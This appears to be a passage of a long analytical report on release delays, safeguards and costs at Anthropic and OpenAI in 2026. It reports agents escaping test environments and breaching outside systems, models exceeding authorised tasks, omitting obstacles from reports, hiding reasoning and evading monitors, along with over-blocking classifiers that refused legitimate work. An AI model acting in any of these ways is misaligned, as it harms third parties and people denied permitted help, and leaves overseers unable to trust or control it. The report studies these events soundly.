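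If that is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Officials may have had other reasons for the controls, or may have worried about what people would find next, since AISI had also made progress against the safeguards. The published part of the letter that ended the controls does not show what their reasons were. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in it on 30 June that the company no longer needed a licence to export the models, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter is good evidence that the controls existed and of when they ended, but the evidence for Amazon's role comes from Anthropic's account.

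The controls lasted 18 days. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often, so over-blocking now affected programmers too. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

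Losing a new product for almost three weeks is a much heavier penalty than most AI developers have faced for a faulty launch. Such a penalty can make developers test for longer, but only if they can tell what would trigger it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier models, because every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks.

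Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic gains from a scale that excuses minor faults, but a published standard would also give developers something definite to test for.

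*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic probably lost fewer customers as a result while Fable 5 was unavailable.

### Tests that reached other organisations

In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. It began the review on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed a breach of its own, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It published the findings a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

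The company calls such evaluations a critical step towards releasing a model, so stopping them for long would also have delayed later products. Its announcement did not mention pausing sales of existing products.

The incidents complicate the case for longer tests. In the release-time formula, testing only ever reduces risk, but here the tests harmed people who had not agreed to take part. Limiting which customers can use a model does not prevent this. Anthropic responded with closer monitoring and stricter checks on whether a test environment can reach the internet. These measures should let it keep testing with less danger to outsiders, though they take time and money.

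### What nine weeks without general sales cost

Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for longer than the seven-week median lead on Epoch AI's index. This restraint appears to have been expensive, though Anthropic kept earning revenue from Opus and its other models in the meantime and has not published how much it gave up.

Claude Code's sales allow a rough estimate of the revenue lost to the delay. At the $2.5 billion run rate that PitchBook reported, the product brings in about $430 million in nine weeks. If the stronger model had raised those sales by 10 per cent, the delay would have cost Anthropic $43 million in revenue, and if it had raised them by half, about $216 million. Both percentages are guesses. The usage credits were a further cost, but less than their $100 million face value, because Anthropic's list prices include a profit margin.

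The company's decision to move researchers and engineers off other work to finish the safeguards sooner is better evidence that it was losing something by waiting. Otherwise, it would have had little reason to move them. The transfer also suggests that the launch was delayed because the safeguards were unfinished.

### Scarce chips and publicity

Anthropic might also have lacked the computing capacity to sell Mythos Preview widely. It was short of capacity in June, when it included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only the first two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until it had enough capacity. If its chips were already fully used in April, a general release would have taken them from other paying customers, so the delay cost less than the sums above suggest.

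Danger, however explains whom Anthropic has excluded much better than scarcity does. A company with too few chips can raise its price or set a quota, and has no need to choose customers by whether they maintain important software. Since June, Anthropic has sold Fable 5 to anyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, although they are the same model at the same price. The two should take about the same computing power per request, so the difference in access must have a cause other than scarcity. Version 5.2 is cheaper still, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that access to it remains limited to vetted organisations. Capacity may have affected how soon Anthropic wanted a general release.

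Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. When a company says that its model is too dangerous to sell, it also tells customers that the model is very capable, and Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest software buyers access to that model. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's analysis show that the claim about exploits was largely true. But a true claim can still be good advertising, and Anthropic could have had both motives. If publicity had been the only aim, Anthropic would have had little reason to keep paying for vetting and tolerating blocked requests once Fable 5 was on sale and the attention had passed.

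### Whether rivals set the date

Anthropic has kept its strongest cyber capabilities restricted through two further versions, even though rivals have come close to matching Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that in later AISI tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also took over the whole simulated network in its best attempts. OpenAI had handled GPT-2 differently, withholding the full model until others had copied it and then releasing it.

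Anthropic released Fable 5 before any rival had matched it in general ability, so it was not waiting for a competitor to make its restraint pointless. *Behold Mythos!* reports that at launch the model scored four points higher than the next best, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

Anthropic may still have hurried because it expected a rival soon. OpenAI was close to releasing GPT-5.6 by the end of June, and Anthropic wrote in its launch post that more capable models would arrive within months. An early June launch is equally consistent with this explanation and with the safeguards being ready by then.

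Internal records could separate these explanations.

| If the main reason was | Company records should show |
|---|---|
| Unfinished safeguards | A required test result set in advance, and a launch date that moved when the classifiers missed it |
| Too few chips | Forecasts in April that a general release would overload the servers, and a launch date tied to new capacity |
| Publicity | Plans for the announcement that came before the cyber test results, or that shaped the decision to restrict access |
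| Competition | A launch date that moved when Anthropic learned of a rival's plans |

Without those records, the public evidence suggests that Anthropic waited because its safeguards were unfinished, and that commercial pressure shortened the wait. Anthropic saved time by adding staff, accepting crude classifiers and launching while AISI was still working.

In June, Anthropic judged its safeguards ready before a rival had an equal model on sale, so it never had to choose between waiting for the safeguards and keeping up with a competitor. A future launch could test its restraint more clearly. If a competitor releases an equal model while Anthropic's safeguards are still failing their tests, and Anthropic keeps waiting, that would be strong evidence of restraint at a real commercial cost.

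## OpenAI in 2026: the Hugging Face breach, GPT-6 Astra and a cancelled release

In early 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no new protections. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, published the employees' account on 29 September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

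Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and had slowed some development to strengthen its security. He did not dispute the emails in the remarks The New York Times published. The employees are anonymous and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI has confirmed part of the complaint. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test or training run in which a model used tools.

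In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before anyone noticed, according to *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal account of OpenAI's and METR's findings published in Hindustan Times. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the breach. Its tests therefore had weaker safeguards than its products. Testers sometimes have to switch off a model's refusals to measure what it can do, but they can still monitor it.

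The launch date for GPT-4o had left staff too little time for tests. According to the emails, the same pressure later led OpenAI to run tests without taking enough time over the precautions that would have made them safe to run.

### Pauses in August

OpenAI was preparing a new model, Astra, when it discovered the breach. Astra was not involved in the breach. The table tracks the release schedule from then until November.

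| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Admitted responsibility for the breach |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, and stopped work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
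| 1 September | Confirmed Astra as its first model at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | Reported that an agent in training had reached the internet, and paused more work |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reported that two weeks later a spokesperson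 said Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because OpenAI had then taken extra time on safety. The breach probably started the delay and the finding about Astra prolonged it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development.

OpenAI slowed down without any promise from its main rival to do the same. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In most of the race models, a developer loses more by slowing down alone, because its rival keeps its speed. Despite the delay, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index two weeks after its release.

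OpenAI did not say how long the delay was, but wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the slowdown is permanent, because monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the work it covers. A cluster that was already full can therefore do about 17 per cent less of that work (1 − 1/1.2). A company whose rivals do not carry out similar monitoring falls slightly further behind them every month, whereas a two-week pause sets it back by two weeks in total.

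### GPT-6 Astra goes on sale

A model reaches the Critical level for cyber capabilities if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra could do this, but that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. Selected organisations got the model first. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, could use its strongest cyber functions.

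That restriction affected OpenAI's sales of defensive cybersecurity, which Forlini reports the company regarded as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI planned to widen access gradually, so it was postponing much of this income. Some of the testers may also become its best customers.

OpenAI launched Astra with safeguards that it expected to block too much, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to security. Excessive caution can hurt outsiders too. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help while dealing with the July attack, but they refused, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

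OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Part of the evidence was a test, based on the July breach, that gave a model a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

AISI found nearly the reverse in a different test. Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through a software supplier, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Everything took place in a simulation, and neither test measured the product customers use. But the two results suggest that Astra had learned to avoid the kind of cheating OpenAI was looking for, but not to respect limits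 in general.

AISI published its results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, but OpenAI had at least some of the findings by launch. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of the launch, includes a section on AISI's alignment tests.

### The September incident and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an agent in a training run got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, much faster than in July, when OpenAI had taken about a week to notice the breach. But staff took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. The rules OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had top priority, staff did not follow those rules.

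OpenAI then stopped other training, tests and tool use with its most capable models. By mid-November it had resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade for ChatGPT and Codex, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. This was not the model in that incident. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or turned to outside tools when this was unsafe. It also did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report that did not name the evaluations.

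Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the persistence that would have made it more useful to customers may also have made it more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI cancelled the release but planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

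### Did the model fail a real safety limit?

OpenAI's stated reason is credible. Jain named particular faults, of a kind that had already caused trouble outside the company. OpenAI also withheld the model just before its annual developer conference, where a new flagship would have been an obvious announcement.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later makes it harder to tell what the limit was. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

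OpenAI evidently does not require each model to match its predecessor on every measure. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or the company may have judged that better behaviour elsewhere made up for it. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard. Outsiders could choose between these explanations if OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's results beside those of the model it released.

OpenAI may also have timed GPT-6.2's release around Anthropic's stock market debut, though nobody is known to have said so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the model came out days before the debut, and that OpenAI advertised better results than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. Insiders did say that OpenAI had timed GPT-4o's launch around a rival's event.

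### A weak product and a good substitute

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have made it a worse product. A business that lets an agent change its software wants the agent to stay within the task and report honestly on what it did. Customers who discovered false reports would have complained or left. OpenAI's commercial interest was therefore partly aligned with safety, unlike with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when users liked the fault. The cancellation is thus weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

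OpenAI still had a new model to offer its customers. The day after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra for a fifth of the price. The safety figures below come from OpenAI's tests, as reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
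| Price per million tokens read / written | $2 / $10 | $10 / $50 |
| Cost per task in a test of scientific work | $5.47 | $23.80 |
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was much safer on both measures than the model it replaced, GPT-6 Sol, which had scored 17.4 and 64.4 per cent. It still did worse than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI was not holding all its products to the standard of its safest one. That may be reasonable, because a less capable model can usually do less damage when it misbehaves.

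GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale, so OpenAI lost only the extra income that GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in beyond these two models, and only until GPT-6.2 replaced it. The original release was planned for October, so customers got their upgraded Astra 17 to 47 days late. The substitute helps explain why OpenAI could afford to cancel the release, though not why it found fault with GPT-6.1 Astra.

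### Legal and political exposure

By late September another accident would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI. Its models had accessed the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Australia's prime minister had criticised the company for being slow to report an intrusion into a public health portal. Members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and it had then broken into a customer's systems, a court could have read internal test results that predicted the problem. In the release-time formula, such records raise s, the company's share of the harm.

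Beaumont (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement also came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. The meeting less clearly gave OpenAI a reason for caution, because Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". OpenAI faced more pressure from Congress, foreign governments and its own recent record than from the White House.

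Investors may also have mattered. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, but in mid-September Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that he wanted to pursue the company's goals without the pressures of being a newly public company. Sceptics suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to wait. The postponement removed one deadline for showing investors a new flagship, but OpenAI still needed investors, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

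These explanations are compatible, and most of them probably apply: testers found a real fault, recent incidents made it dangerous to ignore, and the company had something else to sell. The pauses in training are better evidence that OpenAI would give up something valuable for safety, because they delayed its future models and it had no substitute for the lost research. But OpenAI paused training only after its agents had attacked another company. Two employees had raised the same problem earlier, when fixing it would have meant giving up much less, but OpenAI put its release schedule first.

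### Harm before any sale

Neither the July breach nor the September incident involved a product customers could buy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the danger was like that of a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground (*Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*).

A model can cause harm before its release. During tests and training it may have internet access, powerful tools and weaker safeguards than a commercial product, so a mistake can affect real systems. An employee could misuse it, or thieves could steal it. Models also write much of the code that developers use to train and monitor newer models, and a faulty model could distort experiments in ways researchers would struggle to notice.

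Suppose each month of testing itself causes expected damage of h. A firm that bears all the harm then has an expected cost of

(c + h)·t + D·p₀·e^(−kt)

and its best testing time becomes (1/k)·ln(D·p₀·k / (c + h)). With the invented numbers used earlier, where c is $0.5 billion a month, an h of another $0.5 billion cuts the best testing time from 2.8 months to 1.4 and doubles the risk that remains at release from 5 to 10 per cent. Better isolation and monitoring lower h, so they make it worthwhile to test for longer. The executives who refused to slow the tests to improve monitoring therefore made careful testing more dangerous as well as less thorough.

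The danger of internal use remains whether or not the developer releases the model, because staff can keep using it either way. A developer that cancels a launch but keeps the model for its own research gives up sales and still bears most of the internal risk.

OpenAI has at least once withdrawn a model from its own staff, although no law required it to act. The model, which had attracted attention in May for its mathematics, had posted its results publicly on GitHub despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI improved the safeguards before returning the model to internal use. An employee pointed out that taking the model away had slowed the company's own research. OpenAI did not tell the public about the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened, although it celebrated the model's mathematical success in the meantime.

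Rivalry can also pressure developers to try a model on very difficult tasks long before it has a launch date. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company made the attempt after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded.

### Doubts about the next models

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios for *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their products, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

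The sources worried that more capable models are better at finding ways to earn their training rewards without doing what their developer wanted. Researchers used to catch some of this by reading a model's written reasoning, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra could evade such monitoring more often in some tests gives the claim some support, though OpenAI released that model.

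An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold models back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Neither company announced a general halt at the time. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that OpenAI had released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation the day before. The accounts of two dozen anonymous sources show that the debate was serious, but they don't establish what share of the staff agreed with them.

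One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell narrower products built with them. The companies could still earn money from those models and use them to develop the next generation. But outsiders would find it harder to see how capable the models were, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals are least able to restrain each other when progress is hidden.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. It would have to wait 14 days after training a model before using it internally for research on future models.

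Amodei called the delays costly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considered six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. If so, Anthropic acted before an accident, unlike OpenAI, which had acted after one, although Anthropic could learn from that summer's breaches, including its own. Anthropic could still sell its Mythos and Fable models, which it had updated in the preceding months, so how much revenue it loses will depend on how long the pause lasts and whether its rivals release something better.

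## What Anthropic's share prospectus shows about the cost of waiting

Five weeks before Anthropic paused the general release of new models, it published accounts that allow a rough estimate of what such a pause costs. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a prospectus with the SEC, describing its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. A company can face lawsuits and prosecution over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more trustworthy than leaked run rates, though the 2026 results are unaudited.

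### Revenue from new models

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was $16.3 billion. The table uses figures from the amended filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and growth rates from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. First-quarter revenue and loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

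| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | 132% | $1.7 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (TechCentral.ie) reports that Anthropic says each new version of Claude has increased the company's sales.

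The 80 per cent measures how quickly customers adopt a new model, not how many would have left without it. A programmer who moves from one version of Opus to the next and pays the same as before counts in full towards the 80 per cent. If Anthropic had released the newer version a month late, that programmer might have used the old one for another month.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a developer's revenue can grow more slowly when its models fall behind. Its quarterly revenue grew by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters but by only $5.4 billion between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weak relative to its rivals', as users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

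Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth, because OpenAI began to release the model on 3 September, four weeks before the quarter ended. Anthropic had also cut off customers in August for breaking its policies. It estimates that they supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Growth rates also usually fall as a company gets larger, whatever its competitors do.

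### An estimate for one month

If a developer releases its new models a month late, it loses revenue of roughly

R·n·b

where R is monthly revenue, n is the share that comes from new models, and b is the share of those models' buyers who would go to a rival instead of using an older model. In the third quarter R was $16.96 billion divided by three, or $5.65 billion, and n was at least 0.8. New models therefore brought in about $4.5 billion a month.

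| Buyers who would switch | Revenue lost | Share of the month's revenue | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 billion | 8% | $0.3 billion |
| 25% | $1.13 billion | 20% | $0.8 billion |
| 50% | $2.26 billion | 40% | $1.5 billion |

The last column is smaller because Anthropic avoids some costs when it loses a sale. In the first half of the year, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing power that served customers, according to Grandhi. It also pays fees to partners, mainly the cloud companies that resell Claude. These fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, or about 17 cents per dollar of first-half revenue, according to figures in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). That leaves 68 cents of each dollar, if third-quarter costs were similar. The $0.5 billion a month invented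 for the release-time formula falls between the first two rows.

The switching percentages are guesses, and the true percentage changes from month to month. Few customers have a reason to leave if Anthropic's older model is still the best on the market, but many more might leave if a competitor has just released a better one.

The estimate probably overstates the cost of delaying a single model. Anthropic released several models in the six months that the 80 per cent covers, and the others would have stayed on sale if Fable 5 had been delayed by a month. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity for part of this period, so if customers had left, it could have used the freed chips to serve others.

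On the other hand, the table assumes that customers who switch return after a month. A company that rebuilds its software around a rival's model may stay with that rival for years. If the customers in the first row never came back, Anthropic would have 8 per cent less revenue in every later month as well. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares. If that value fell in proportion to revenue, the loss would be $120 billion, more than 250 times the revenue lost in the first month. The cost therefore depends more on how many customers return than on how many leave.

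### How easily customers switch

*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that usage-based billing accounted for 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and that many customers have no long-term contract, so they can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. In the same period, 48 per cent of revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic warns that these companies could favour their own AI models.

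The loss could also be sudden. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. At the third quarter's rate, that averages roughly $280 million a month per customer, so losing one could cost well over half the amount in the table's first row.

In August customers were turning to cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026). On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to many models, cheaper open models processed more than half of the text that month, up from 13 per cent in April. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there.

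Vercel's customers had probably moved their simpler, high-volume work to cheap models while continuing to pay Anthropic for work they valued more. An AI developer's income depends much more on its share of spending than on its share of text. Vercel's customers can also change models with unusually little effort, so their behaviour may overstate how much other customers switch.

Other figures suggest considerable customer loyalty. Anthropic reported "net revenue retention" of about 900 per cent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now spend about $900, even counting those who left or spent less. Large customers are also using more of Anthropic's products, which gives them more to replace if they switch. More than half of those who spent at least $100,000 in the past year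 used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

In the PitchBook analysis *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) likewise argued that the cost of switching persists after leads on benchmarks fade. But high retention in a fast-growing market is only limited evidence of loyalty, because a company could spend nine times as much on Claude as it did a year earlier and still give most of its new work to OpenAI.

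The slowdown in the third quarter suggests an upper limit for the table. If revenue had grown by 144 per cent again, it would have reached about $28 billion. Actual revenue was 40 per cent lower, the same percentage as in the bottom row. The gap had other causes too, so it would be unreasonable to attribute all of it to customers who switched. A figure of 50 per cent therefore looks too high, even for a quarter in which Anthropic's models had fallen behind.

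### Falling prices

Delay also costs a developer money because the price of any given level of performance is falling. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research company, that the cost of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. This 97 per cent fall averages about 15 per cent a month. If the same rate applied to a new model, a month's delay would reduce the price its developer could charge by about 15 per cent.

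Prices probably fall more slowly for the best models, because few competitors can match them at first. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent in September, only a little more than the Morningstar figure implies for a single month. But in July OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its earlier level, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, for half the price of Opus 5.5.

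Cheaper models may not reduce the industry's revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90 per cent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. A company can still lose revenue if the extra usage goes to competitors.

### Bills that do not fall with sales

Anthropic has to book most of its computing capacity years in advance. News outlets have published very different totals for these commitments, mainly because they count different contracts.

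| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $417 billion | Rent for chips and servers under deals made since late 2025 | TechCentral.ie |
| Up to $807 billion | All the contracts in the October filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel | Muppidi and Hirsch |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed by the time of the November amendment | Rijo |

Even the lowest figure equals more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About half of the $895.4 billion is due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion within a year of 30 September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion in that year, less than the payments due.

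One agreement, with SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December (terms quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). That monthly cost is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic can cancel this contract from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but it must pay for much of its other capacity even if it doesn't use it.

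Money that a company owes in any case should not affect when it launches, but fixed contracts make lost sales more expensive. A company that rents chips by the month can rent fewer when customers leave, while one that has to pay for them regardless saves nothing unless it finds another use for them, such as research.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term capacity. This capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, but Anthropic could have cut some of this spending if it had fewer customers. As multi-year contracts replace short-term capacity, Anthropic will pay less for each chip but will be able to cut less of its spending when a late launch drives customers away.

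Anthropic can nonetheless afford to wait. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before receiving any money from its share sale. The largest monthly loss in the estimate is $2.3 billion of revenue, less than 2 per cent of that amount. The contracts would become dangerous if growth stopped for a year or more, so they are a strong reason to stay competitive but a much weaker reason to release a particular model this month instead of next.

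### Safety as a selling point

Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic does not have to choose between safety and sales. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told Fortune businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, Anthropic recovers part of the cost of a delay because customers pay for the better product.

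This works best for faults that would hurt the customer, such as those in GPT-6.1 Astra. A bank has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other people from building biological weapons, because it would share the benefit with everyone else.

Some safeguards make the product less attractive. In its prospectus, Anthropic discusses its rule of keeping Fable customers' data, which thezvi lists among the company's problems in the third quarter. Anthropic also tells investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals. Such warnings are partly a legal formality, so this one does not show that the precautions have already hurt the company much. But a company that expected the commercial benefits of safety always to outweigh the drawbacks would have little reason to include it.

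The prospectus also contains evidence that Anthropic has accepted such costs. The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and disclosed this while it was trying to attract investors. The customers it cut off in August had accounted for more than $1.5 billion in revenue. Cutting them off is weaker evidence of caution, because Anthropic had collected money from them for months and the total does not separate dangerous uses from other policy breaches.

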